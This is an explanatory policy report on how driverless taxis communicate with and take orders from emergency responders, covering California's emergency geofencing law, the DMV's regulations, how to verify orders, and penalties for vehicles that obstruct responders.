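The simplest signal from a vehicle to responders is a lamp that shows when software is driving. SAE International's recommended practice J3134 covers these marker lamps, and Mercedes-Benz has received approval to use turquoise ones. Red, amber and blue already have meanings on the road, so turquoise is less likely to cause confusion. Singapore's rules for trials provide for distinctive lighting in automated mode, and China has drafted a national standard for marker lamps.

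A mode lamp is most useful on a car with someone in the driver's seat, because a police officer can't otherwise tell whether that person is driving. It adds little on an empty taxi that is moving. But a firefighter about to kneel in front of a stopped taxi would want to know that the software is off, and each company currently shows this in its own way. A common lamp would help, but it should have a separate "disabled" light, because an unlit lamp could also mean a flat battery.

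Some companies use more than lamps to signal. In 2020 Waymo added a roof dome that displayed identifiers to help riders find their car. By 2023 the dome could also show symbols, such as a warning that a pedestrian was crossing, and the cars could play audio alerts for emergency responders. Zoox mostly uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. In China, Baidu's and Pony.ai's taxis appear to signal mainly through their movement.

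These examples come from Tran, Dey and Tomitsch's *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on external interfaces. They searched four databases in July 2025 and found 2,400 records, of which 512 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. They found another 108 in the reference lists of earlier reviews. They sorted the 620 publications by topic and compared them with companies' patents, prototypes and working vehicles, and with regulations.

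Designs for vehicle signals are converging only in part. Researchers broadly agree that some communication is necessary, and that a vehicle should show what it is doing rather than tell people what to do. An instruction such as "walk" is dangerous if two people read it and only one has a clear path. Researchers still disagree about whether vehicles need special interfaces at all, given how much people learn from a car's braking, and about whether lights, text or sound work best. More publications cover lights (163) and displays (153) than sound (44).

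Tran and colleagues describe a funnel. Researchers and designers have proposed signals ranging from animated eyes to crossings projected on the road. Companies put only a few simple designs into service, and regulators permit fewer still, mostly lamps in set colours. This narrowing doesn't prove that lamps work best, because existing lighting rules already restrict the colours and positions of lamps, which gives manufacturers a good reason to choose a design that fits them.

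### From pedestrians to responders

Pedestrians feature in 424 of the publications, while construction-site workers and first responders together feature in only three. The second figure may be slightly low, because Tran and colleagues took this information from titles and abstracts.

The typical experiment, often run in virtual reality, tests whether a person will cross in front of an approaching car. Earlier reviews found that virtual reality studies tend to show clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. A pedestrian needs to know whether the car will yield and can wait if unsure, but a firefighter may already be touching the car and can't wait. The firefighter needs to know whether the car will stay where it is for the next ten minutes.

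Some of the findings should also apply to responders. If pedestrians struggle to read a display in bad weather or bright light, responders will too, and the strobes on a fire engine will make it even harder to read. The preference for information over instructions also makes sense at an emergency scene, where several people may be looking at the same car.

Other findings may not apply to responders. The public would have to learn what coloured lights mean, which is a standard objection to using them, but responders already train for driverless cars and could learn a simple code if every company used the same one. Pedestrians also seldom give a car orders, and only about half a dozen of the publications look at gestures or spoken requests to the vehicle, the signals that matter most to a police officer.

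### Acknowledging an order

When a responder orders a car to move, the movement itself is usually enough acknowledgement, whether or not the car has a human driver. If a driverless car starts to reverse as soon as a firefighter waves it back, it needs no display to show that it is following the order. An explicit acknowledgement is most useful when the order is to stay stopped, because a car that has accepted that order looks exactly like one waiting for a gap in traffic.

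A car's reply to a responder should name the order it has recognized. A light that means only "I have detected you" could reassure a paramedic even if the software has classified their raised palm as a greeting. The word "Holding" or "Reversing", shown in large letters and spoken aloud, would let the paramedic catch the mistake. If the car can't do what the responder wants, it should also show that and give a short reason, such as "Person behind", so the responder knows whether to clear the way, repeat the gesture or call the company.

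A false acknowledgement is worse than none, because somebody might trust it and step behind the car. The car should therefore show the word "Holding" only once it has applied its brakes and blocked any new path, not as soon as the software has classified the gesture. Only 14 of the 620 publications focus on failures and misleading signals, so tests with real crews should cover them.

### An officer, a bystander and a red light

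Suppose an empty taxi is first in the queue at a red light, with an ambulance stuck behind it. A police officer stands in the middle of the junction, next to a patrol car with its lights flashing, and waves the taxi forward. On the far kerb, a woman in an orange work jacket holds up her palm.

The software detects both people and tracks their arms for a second or two. It classifies the officer's gesture as "forward" and the woman's as "stop", with similar confidence. It could not choose between them from the gestures alone.

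The software then checks for signs of authority. The officer has a uniform, a patrol car and a position in the middle of the road. The woman is wearing a jacket that a flagger might wear, but she is standing on the pavement with no sign or cones near her, and other drivers are ignoring her. The software classifies the officer as probably in charge. It still has to check whether the wave is for the taxi or the van in the next lane. The officer is facing the taxi, which suggests the wave is for the taxi but doesn't prove it.

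The taxi can check whether it has interpreted the officer's signal correctly by displaying "Moving forward" and creeping up to the stop line. If the officer keeps waving, the interpretation was correct. If the officer raises a palm, the only loss is a second or two for the ambulance. The taxi no longer treats the red light as a reason to stop, but it keeps checking for collisions.

The woman has no authority to stop the taxi, but she may have a good reason to try, such as a child on a scooter about to come out from behind the patrol car. The taxi should treat her palm as a warning, carefully scan the part of the junction she is facing, and cross slowly, as a careful human driver would.

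If the software can't determine whether the woman is a flagger, it has two conflicting orders. The taxi should stay where it is, show the officer that it has detected a second signal, and call for remote help immediately. The officer can then wave the woman away or walk over to the taxi.

If the officer instead held up a palm and the woman waved the taxi on, a mistake about authority would send an empty car through a red light into a junction that the police had closed. The software should require much stronger evidence of authority before it crosses a red light than before it stops, because crossing on a stranger's signal could kill somebody, while stopping briefly for one usually delays the taxi by a few seconds.

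## Emergency exclusion zones and the misuse of override powers

An officer's wave can direct only cars close enough to detect it. When a gas main breaks, a fire captain also needs to keep away taxis a mile off that are heading towards the leak. She can do this with an exclusion zone, an area that a responder orders a fleet to leave or avoid. A single message can redirect every car a company runs, so a mistaken or forged message can do far more damage than a mistaken wave.

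### How a responder clears an area

The captain tells her dispatcher which blocks to clear and for how long. The dispatcher sends the order to every driverless taxi company in the city, because one company can't redirect another's cars, as with Waymo and Zoox. He might describe the area as an intersection and a radius, a list of streets or a set of map coordinates. Each company turns that description into a boundary on its own map and sends it to its cars. This step can introduce errors. Two companies might draw "the 400 block of Main Street" differently, for example, because the phrase doesn't specify whether the side streets are closed.

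Cars outside the boundary are easier to manage. Their software plans routes around the zone, and the company stops accepting rides that begin or end inside it. If a taxi is already on its way to a customer in the zone, the company has to cancel the ride or arrange a pickup at the edge.

Cars inside the exclusion zone have to find a way out that avoids the leak, on streets that fire engines are trying to enter. At Los Angeles's density of about seven Waymos per square mile, a circle with a half-mile radius would contain five or six. If they all head for the same exit and the first one stops, the others are stuck behind it. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". A taxi parked out of the way may do less harm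 by staying there, so the captain should be able to choose between "keep out", "leave" and "stay parked".

A car that has lost its network connection won't receive the message and will keep using its old map until it reconnects or its sensors detect that the road is closed.

### California's geofencing clause

Californian law calls this kind of order an "emergency geofencing message". The legislature added it to the Vehicle Code in 2024, as section 38751, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces the text. Subdivision (d) contains four rules:

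1. Any "emergency response official" may send such a message to a manufacturer.
2. Within two minutes of receiving one, the company "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified" in the message.
3. When an official gives notice of wanting to use this power, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply everything the official needs to know to send messages and the company needs to handle them.
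4. The message must give an initial duration "based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency", and an official may extend it where necessary.

The definitions in subdivision (a) are broad. A message can be sent by any "commonly available" means of communication, so a phone call or an email would presumably qualify. It can identify the place by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary method. Officials include, but are not limited to, dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. An emergency is "a sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

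The clause covers vehicles with no human operator on board, including heavy lorries, which the section exempts from some of its other duties. It doesn't limit the size of the area or the total length of the closure, or require the company to check who sent the message or confirm that it has acted. It also makes no exception for passengers or for people waiting for a taxi inside the zone.

The company has two minutes to send the direction, but the clause sets no deadline for the cars to leave. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* incorrectly describes two minutes as the limit for a car to detour or leave. At 25 mph a taxi covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could be well outside the zone when the dispatcher sends the message and inside it before the company has passed it on. In heavy traffic, the taxi might need another ten minutes to get out. Responders therefore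 still need somebody at the edge of the scene.

A law requiring every car to leave the exclusion zone within two minutes would be impossible to obey in a traffic jam and might encourage hasty driving around fire crews. But the legislature could have required companies to report how many of their cars were still inside, since they already know that number and the captain doesn't.

### How regulators narrowed the definition

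The state's motor vehicle department first proposed a stricter rule. Its April 2025 draft, published for comment, defined an "avoidance area" as a place where "operation of autonomous vehicles is prohibited" until the agency that sent the message let travel resume. California DMV (2025) deleted that wording in a revised text that December. A company must now direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the initial duration or any extension the official specifies. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that "stakeholders" had objected that the draft went beyond the statute, and that the department agreed.

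Under the draft, a taxi that drove into the zone would have been operating in a prohibited area, whatever the company had done, but a company seems to comply with the final definition if it sends the direction on time, even if a car then fails to follow it. The department may still interpret the rule more strictly. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the department's warning that a permit could be suspended if vehicles violate a restriction. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, also says the cars are barred from entering.

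The final rule also makes zones expire automatically, whereas the draft would have kept them closed until somebody reopened them. This prevents a forgotten closure from lasting for days. However, a captain busy with a gas leak may forget to extend her original one-hour closure, and taxis would then drive back in. Companies could easily avoid this by contacting the dispatcher ten minutes before a zone expires.

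### What has happened since July 2026

There seem to be no public reports of anyone sending an emergency geofencing message since the clause took effect. This is only weak evidence that nobody has sent one, because reporters would have little reason to cover a closure that worked.

The clause could have had an early test on 4 July 2026, three days after it took effect, when dozens of Waymos got stuck around San Francisco's fireworks. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had added to the congestion and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre. City officials may not yet have had a working channel for geofencing messages. If they gave notice on 1 July, Waymo had until mid-August to set one up.

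In October the city closed streets to driverless taxis in advance for the Fleet Week air show. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that transport officials barred Waymo and Zoox from operating in all of the Presidio and much of the Marina and the Embarcadero. Officials often do this for big events, such as the Outside Lands music festival, but had never done it for Fleet Week. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) describes part of the restriction as a ban on Waymo pick-ups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near the Wharf. A ban on pick-ups and drop-offs is weaker than a ban on driving through, and it might leave empty cars circling the crowd.

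An air show on a published date is neither sudden nor unexpected, so section 38751 can't have been the basis for that closure. The city presumably relied on the companies' cooperation, since its mayor has little authority to set standards for the cars.

A federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026 would let officials across the country geofence areas. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes this as a power for emergencies, while The Voice (2026) reports that it would also cover major events. It would be better to keep emergency powers separate from those for events. Parade organisers, for example, have weeks to consult companies and residents, so they don't need a procedure that skips consultation to save lives.

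A much larger exclusion came in November 2026, when the motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off California's freeways. The company attributed the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, having previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Waymo can evidently remove a whole class of road from its cars' routes. But a regulator's order doesn't have to take effect within two minutes, so this is weak evidence of how the company would handle a gas leak.

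### Drones near wildfires

Firefighters have had exclusion zones in the air for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration can close the airspace over a wildfire with a temporary flight restriction, which applies to drone pilots as well as airlines. The restriction is a published notice that each pilot has to look up and obey.

Some drones do not stay out of emergency exclusion zones. On 9 January 2025 a small drone hit a water-dropping plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, making a hole in its wing and putting it out of service for several days. The drone's pilot had launched it from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, and had lost sight of it by the time it reached the plane. The pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal offence, but this came too late to help the crews, who had lost the use of an aircraft while houses were burning.

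Manufacturers can build such restrictions into a drone. For years DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software that stopped its drones from taking off in certain areas. In the same month as the collision, DJI replaced those blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, arguing that operators should decide whether to fly. The change helps pilots with a legitimate reason to fly in a restricted area, such as a search team with permission, but it also means that firefighting plane crews rely on every nearby hobbyist to heed the warnings.

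With a driverless taxi fleet, responders need to reach only one company, and nobody on board can dismiss the order. This may change when people own driverless cars. The motor vehicle department's new rules use the term "end user" for someone who owns or leases one, but the geofencing clause is addressed only to the manufacturer and "its fleet". The state should settle whether that includes privately owned or leased cars before they become common.

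### Orders that cover too much

Goodall worries about how easy it could become to close a whole city. The study's main historical case is Boston in 2013, where two bombs at the marathon on 15 April killed three spectators and injured hundreds. Four days later, while police searched for the surviving suspect, the governor asked people in the Boston area to stay indoors. Public transport shut down, nearly all businesses closed, and the authorities ordered taxis off the streets for part of the day. The lockdown lasted about 16 hours. Police searched a 20-block area building by building, but the suspect was outside it. A resident found him in a boat after the governor lifted the request.

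Staying indoors was voluntary. In a survey of 500 Massachusetts residents afterwards, 91 per cent approved of what the government had done. National opinion was more divided. In a poll during the search, 48 per cent worried that the government would go too far, and 41 per cent that it wouldn't go far enough.

Forcing everybody to stay at home would have been much harder. Boston has one police officer for every 317 residents, or one on duty for every 634 if officers work alternating 12-hour shifts. Goodall compares this with a usual crowd-control ratio of one officer per 100 people, which would take about six times as many police. No city could pay for that for long. Lost business also cost an estimated $250 million to $330 million. These costs limit how often governments impose lockdowns, how long they last and how large an area they cover.

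Driverless cars would remove much of the work of enforcing a travel ban. With the cooperation of only a few vehicle companies or map providers, a government could close a road on the map without sending an officer to block it. Passengers in a car without a steering wheel couldn't drive themselves away, and remote staff couldn't help everybody, according to Goodall's staffing estimate. Goodall argues that if imposing a ban takes little more than a message, governments may impose bans more often, over wider areas and for longer.

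This is a prediction, and nobody has yet locked down a city this way. It also depends on how many people travel in driverless cars. If San Francisco excluded all its Waymos now, most residents would still drive, cycle or catch a bus. But some people would have trouble. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, gave the examples of a janitor going home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician on the way to the hospital. Smith accepted restrictions during big events as a short-term measure in some situations, but not as a permanent answer.

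Goodall proposes several limits. Elected leaders should take part in any decision to close a whole city rather than leave it to commanders at the scene. They should ask for voluntary cooperation first. If that isn't enough, they should choose the least restrictive measure that works, covering the smallest area, the shortest time and the fewest kinds of transport. Exceptions should cover medical emergencies, essential workers, caregivers, families trying to reunite and people with special needs. Officials should review the closure regularly, and it should end automatically unless they renew it.

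California's clause partly meets the last of these limits, because every message must give a duration. But it doesn't cap extensions, and it apparently lets the same dispatcher close a single block or a whole county. Goodall mentions a Massachusetts law that requires two hours' notice before a city imposes a curfew. That delay would be too long during a gas leak, but reasonable for a closure that will last several days. California could let any dispatcher close up to, say, a square mile for two hours, and require a named senior official to authorize anything larger or longer.

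### A wildfire with passengers on the road

Suppose a wildfire comes over a ridge above a hillside neighbourhood. One main road leads down to the city, and a narrow back road runs along the ridge. A dispatcher sends a message that closes the whole neighbourhood to driverless vehicles, to keep the main road free for fire engines.

A couple are already in a taxi inside the zone. The order helps them by directing their car to leave. But the boundary on the map marks the edge of the closed area, not the fire. If the software is set to find only the shortest way out, it may take them down the back road towards the flames.

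Their neighbour is blind and has just ordered a taxi. The clause makes no exception for pick-ups, so the company cancels the ride. A woman in the next valley is also in a taxi, and her only road out runs through the closed neighbourhood. Her taxi treats that road as closed and parks, although the road would have been safe for another half hour.

The dispatcher had a good reason to keep taxis away, and was not careless or malicious. In January 2025, drivers fleeing the Palisades fire abandoned their cars in gridlock, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside to let fire engines through. Empty taxis would make a jam like that worse, but an empty taxi at the right address could save someone who can't drive.

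An order for a wildfire should therefore treat occupied and empty cars differently. It should name an exit route that cars with passengers may use, even where the route crosses the zone. The company should immediately tell the dispatcher how many people in the zone are waiting for a ride and where they are, so that the dispatcher can admit a few taxis or send a bus. Goodall's exceptions support this approach, but somebody has to write them into the message before the fire starts, because a dispatcher won't have time to draft them during an evacuation.

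If no new instruction arrives, the woman's car should be allowed to disobey on the same grounds as the taxi facing floodwater, because staying put would expose her to grave danger. This danger will be harder for the car to judge, since smoke can hide both the fire and the road. Her account of what she can see should count, and she should have a quick way to reach a human at the company. If she decides she would be safer on foot, the car must let her out.

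### False orders

People without authority may also try to give orders. Someone could pose as a dispatcher on the phone, just as Bickman's fake guard posed as a real one on the pavement. The clause gives a company two minutes to act on a message but doesn't require it to check the sender. Swatting, in which false emergency calls send armed police to somebody's home, shows that some people will abuse emergency channels out of spite.

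Copied credentials are harder to catch because messages sent with them look genuine. The agency has to discover the copy and cancel it, which may take days. A compromised computer system could be even worse, because an intruder who controlled a dispatch centre's system or a company's link to its cars could send orders that pass every ordinary check, perhaps to thousands of vehicles.

People can also use an object to give a car a false order, which leaves the car no identity to check. Protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars with traffic cones in 2023. Each cone stops only one car, someone has to be there to place it, and anyone can free the car by removing it. A car designed to ignore cones would be much more dangerous than one that such pranks occasionally stop.

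The damage from a false order depends on what the sender wants. Someone who falsely orders a taxi to stop may be planning to rob the passenger. A false exclusion zone could remove every driverless taxi from a district just as the bars close. A false cancellation may be the most dangerous, because it could send cars back into a cloud of gas. Companies should therefore check an order to reopen an area at least as carefully as an order to close it.

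Security measures can also lock out a real firefighter. After the July fireworks, Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" on Waymo's cars, ABC7 San Francisco reported. He does not blame an identity check in the quoted passage, but each additional check is one more thing that can fail in an emergency.

### What the safeguards cost in time

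Neither companies nor emergency agencies seem to have published timings for checks on geofencing orders, so the delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it helps against | Delay before the cars respond |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a known number | Impostors, some copied credentials | One to three minutes, far longer if lines are busy |
| Credentials agreed in advance | Impostors | A few seconds |
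| Narrow commands | Every kind of misuse, by limiting the damage | None |
| Time limits | Forgotten or excessive closures | None at first, but someone must renew the order |
| Logs | Misuse that would otherwise leave no trace | None |
| Later review | Abuse by genuine officials | None |

In a call-back, the company rings the dispatch centre on a number it already has and asks whether the order is genuine. This defeats most impostors, but the company and the centre are both likely to be busy in a disaster, as they were during the December 2025 power cut. A call-back could easily use up the whole two minutes. For a small closure, the company should redirect its cars first and ring back while they are moving.

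Checking credentials is much faster if the agency and the company have exchanged them beforehand, and the 30-business-day set-up period is an obvious time for that exchange. The credentials also need to work for crews who come from a neighbouring county to help. RapidSOS, which connects devices and data to emergency call centres, offers vehicle makers a system that gives verified officials temporary control of a vehicle, along with a remote kill switch. RapidSOS advertises links to more than 23,500 agencies but gives no example of a driverless fleet using the system. A shared service like this would spare dispatchers from dealing with each company separately. It would also be a very attractive target for attackers, because one break-in could reach every connected fleet.

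Narrow commands probably offer the best balance between security and usefulness. If the channel can carry only an area, a duration and a choice between "keep out", "leave" and "stay parked", an intruder who takes it over still can't steer a car into a crowd. Responders lose some flexibility, but they can telephone the company about anything unusual.

Logs and later review add no delay, and they are the main protection against authorized officials who misuse their power. A useful log would record who sent the order, why, what area it covered, how long it lasted and how many cars were inside. Someone outside the agency then has to read it. These records could reveal where passengers were going, so reviewers should see the number of riders but not their names. Goodall similarly asks authorities to protect the privacy of people affected by a lockdown.

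### How much proof each order needs

A company that receives an order can make two mistakes. It can refuse a genuine order, causing harm D, or obey a false one, causing harm F. If p is the probability that the order is genuine, obeying does less expected harm than refusing when

p > F ÷ (F + D)

Suppose someone in a dark uniform steps in front of a driverless car and holds up a hand. Stopping for an impostor usually wastes a minute, while driving past a real officer could kill somebody. If the second harm is 19 times as bad as the first, the car should stop whenever the chance that the person is a real officer exceeds 1 in 20, without first requiring a password.

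If the same person then asks the car to move, obeying an impostor could let a thief take the car or send it across a junction that the police have closed. If that mistake is about as bad as refusing a real responder, the car should obey only when the person is more likely than not to be genuine, and a badge check becomes worth a few seconds' delay. The proof required should also depend on the kind of movement. Creeping five metres to the kerb with the collision sensors on needs much less proof than unlocking the steering wheel.

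A fleet-wide order can affect thousands of people, and its sender may be in another country. If closing a district to every car for a day on a false order would do nine times as much harm as refusing a genuine one, the company should be 90 per cent sure the order is genuine before it obeys. These figures are invented, and the required certainty depends on the harms involved. After a chemical leak, refusing a genuine order could be catastrophic, so the company would need less proof.

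A company can partly obey an order to close a large area while it checks that the order is genuine. It could immediately stop sending cars into the area, a step it can reverse within a minute if the order turns out to be false. Before ordering the cars already inside to leave, it could verify the credentials, ring the dispatch centre and, for the largest closures, get a second official to confirm.

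A stop order also needs a follow-up check, because the passenger may be alone with whoever gave it. The car should keep its doors locked from the outside until a remote employee has looked through the cameras and spoken to the passenger. An order to open the doors is separate from an order to stop and needs more proof. If the employee can't be reached, a firefighter can still break a window.

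## What laws and standards require, and what follows when an order is ignored

Since 1 July 2026, a company that runs driverless cars in California has had to answer a responder's emergency call within 30 seconds. The law that created this duty sets no fine for answering late. California has the most detailed rules in the United States, but it is adding penalties for breaking them only in stages.

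### What California requires

The duties come from Assembly Bill 1777, the 2024 law that also created the geofencing message. The state's motor vehicle department, the DMV, added detailed regulations in April 2026. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a company must:

- run a free emergency line whenever one of its vehicles is on a public road, and have a human who is aware of the whole fleet's situation pick up within 30 seconds;
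- fit each vehicle with a two-way voice device that connects a responder to a human within 30 seconds;
- give that human the ability to immobilise the vehicle, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs;
- in an emergency, give police and firefighters access to any override that lets a person in the vehicle move it, and train them to use it.

A recorded message doesn't satisfy the first duty, but a company could apparently pick up in five seconds and then put the dispatcher on hold, because the statute sets no time limit for doing what the caller asks. Nobody can follow more than 2,000 Waymos in San Francisco and Los Angeles at once, so being aware of the whole fleet presumably means having a live map of it. The remote powers are joined by "or", as in the state's rules for remote assistants, so it is again unclear whether the power to immobilise is enough by itself.

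The override duty covers only vehicles "equipped with an override system". A Zoox has no controls for a person on board, so its maker has nothing to give access to. A company can avoid the duty by removing the steering wheel, although this makes the vehicle harder for a fire crew to move. The clause also requires access only for law enforcement and firefighters. A paramedic stuck behind a Waymo may call the emergency line but has no right under this clause to take manual control. The clause does not prohibit companies from making access depend on a call to them, as Waymo and Tesla do.

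Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from the voice and override duties, though their operators still need the emergency line. The exemption mattered little in 2024 because California banned driverless vehicles that heavy, but the April regulations lifted that ban, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. The DMV may write responder rules for lorries after consulting the Highway Patrol. The DMV also keeps lorries off local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. Fire crews are therefore more likely to meet a driverless lorry on a main road than in a narrow street. However, a lorry blocking a main road is much harder to push aside than a taxi.

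The DMV enforces the voice, override and emergency line duties for lighter vehicles through its permits. It cannot renew a permit or approve a larger operating area until the company certifies its own compliance. Testing permits last two years, so a company with no plans to expand may not have to certify for some time.

### What companies objected to

The California DMV accepted many of the industry's objections while drafting the regulations. It says it changed its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants to match SAE International's after companies complained that the draft departed from industry practice. It restored the two-year testing permit and dropped a rule that would have required lorry companies to list every local road they meant to use. It also stopped collecting reports of every disengagement, because companies had to include routine and precautionary disengagements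 and the department had learned little about safety from the reports.

The DMV kept its requirement that companies submit a safety case. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that commenters thought the requirement went further than industry definitions of a safety case, such as the one in the standard UL 4600, but the DMV disagreed. Others feared that outside experts reviewing the documents would leak trade secrets, and the DMV replied that contracts would keep them confidential. It conceded that companies could describe their evidence instead of submitting all of it.

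Of the requirements that survived this process, the report on immobilised vehicles is probably the most useful to responders. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that applies to deploy driverless vehicles to report those that became immobilised in the previous 12 months. After companies commented, the department clarified that the manual intervention in such cases includes a human driving the vehicle away. That should cover a firefighter who moves a stalled taxi, though companies have not always known when this happened. During the December 2025 power cut, Waymo knew of only two of the four or more cars that responders had moved.

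### A notice is not a fine

Since July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless taxi break a traffic law can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company, which has 72 hours to respond. Previously, the officer had no driver to ticket. The DMV can use the notice in decisions about the company's permit and can demand more information about violations or risky behaviour.

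A notice carries no payment, unlike a traffic ticket, which requires a driver to pay a set amount or contest it in court. News reports and the DMV itself nonetheless describe issuing a notice as citing the company. In California, a human driver who disobeys an officer can be jailed for up to six months, but when an empty car does the same, the company has to explain the conduct to a regulator.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. A fine of a few hundred dollars would not matter to a company with 4,000 cars, but losing its permit would end its business in the state. Notices from many police forces could also reveal a fault that each force had seen only once. But a city gets no money for its officers' time, and an officer who has just spent ten minutes moving a taxi may not want to spend ten more on paperwork with no visible result.

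Notices are also easier to apply to some failures than to others. Going through a red light is an obvious violation. Ignoring a hand signal is harder to classify, because California's law against disobeying an officer covers only wilful refusal, and failing to recognise a wave is not a refusal. An officer might have to rely on the duty to make way for a siren instead. A taxi that stops legally to pick up a passenger and then blocks a fire engine may not have committed a moving violation until the siren comes within range.

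San Francisco firefighters can also report a blocked route informally by scanning a QR code on a Waymo. Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that this works only some of the time.

### Restricting a permit

The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk of death or injury, or an imminent hazard. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Under the April regulations, it can also limit fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive.

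The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. Three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another tried to get past the Highway Patrol's traffic break on I-280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

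Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted anyway because earlier corrective measures had not stopped Waymo's cars from entering construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year.

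This is the clearest example so far of a regulator imposing a serious penalty after a driverless car failed to comply with officers' control of a road. The DMV took five days to act and did not wait for someone to be hurt. Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states. But the DMV gave repeated entry into construction zones as its reason, so the traffic break alone might not have led to the penalty.

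A permit restriction also works best when the failures share a type of road or weather. One ambulance getting stuck on Natoma Street would hardly justify the DMV closing the street to Waymo. A cap on fleet size would make more sense for the long waits on Waymo's emergency line. The DMV could hold the fleet at its current size until Waymo shows that it answers calls on time during a surge.

### Fines from July 2028

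On 30 September 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 1246, which adds fines and a duty to send help and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Damon Conklin of the League of California Cities had argued for the bill in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), saying that existing law does not require companies to provide any help at the scene.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires a company to send a local incident technician immediately when a responder or dispatch centre asks for one, or when the company learns that one of its vehicles is stuck in traffic or blocking emergency access. The technician must be able to drive the vehicle away or tow it. If a shared fault disables much of a fleet, the company must immediately tell local dispatchers where the affected cars are and what condition they are in. This notice would have helped San Francisco's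 dispatchers during the power cut, when they had to find out about stranded Waymos one call at a time.

City and county lawyers will be able to sue for penalties. A court may impose up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician or give the required warning, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

The 30 minutes start when a responder asks for a technician, not when the car blocks the road. When a Waymo held up the ambulance near Natoma Street, city staff first asked the company to move it at 5:28 p.m. If they had requested a technician then, the larger penalty would have been available from 5:58. The three and a half minutes that a deputy constable lost in Dallas would fall far short of the threshold. The fine therefore deters companies from abandoning cars for long periods, but does little to prevent the short delays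 that matter most to a patient who has stopped breathing.

The penalties are also small. San Francisco identified 42 reports of trouble during the power cut. If each had led to the maximum penalty for a single car, the total would have been $420,000. The reporting requirements may have more influence. Every quarter, companies will have to report their technicians' response times and how they handled responders' requests, and the DMV will publish summary statistics for each company.

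A company that breaks the 30-second rule for answering calls will not be fined, because the rule and the penalties are in different chapters of the code. From 2028, the chapter containing the rule will also require companies to have enough remote staff and communications capacity to respond immediately, unless a wider network failure outside their control cuts off their vehicles. The exception is fair to the companies, but it leaves responders without help in the kind of disaster where they most need a control that works locally.

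An earlier version of the bill, which GovBuddy also summarises, would have required every commercial driverless vehicle to have a manual override with which technicians and responders could steer, brake and relocate it. Under the final text, a vehicle without manual controls qualifies if the company's remote staff can do any one of three things: put it in neutral so that responders can push it, make it move as responders direct, or turn it off. If the vehicle still can't be relocated, the company must send a technician or a tow truck. The company's staff will have the remote controls, although SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* summarises this as letting emergency officials shut down or move vehicles remotely.

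Opponents disliked the bill's level of detail. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment on the April draft by the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, argued that rigid instructions were replacing performance-based standards and that the bill would restart a regulatory process that had already taken two years. The objection has some force against a compulsory steering control, which would have ruled out vehicles like the Zoox. It is weaker against the final law, which leaves the DMV to set reasonable arrival times for technicians based on traffic, location and type of incident.

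### San Francisco's proposal

Rather than wait until 2028, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed in July 2026 to charge companies when their vehicles impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. Chan described the charge as a "cost recovery fee", though headlines called it a fine. Such a fee should only repay what the incident cost the city, whereas a fine can be large enough to deter a company. The fee might be a few hundred dollars for a crew that spends ten minutes moving a taxi.

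The part about false reports could bring in more money. If San Francisco gets as many calls about sleeping passengers as Austin does, the city could charge a fee each time an ambulance arrives to find a passenger who is only drowsy. Companies might then tell their staff to hesitate before calling 911, and one of those passengers may have had a heart attack. The fee should apply only when staff have not made a reasonable attempt to check on the passenger.

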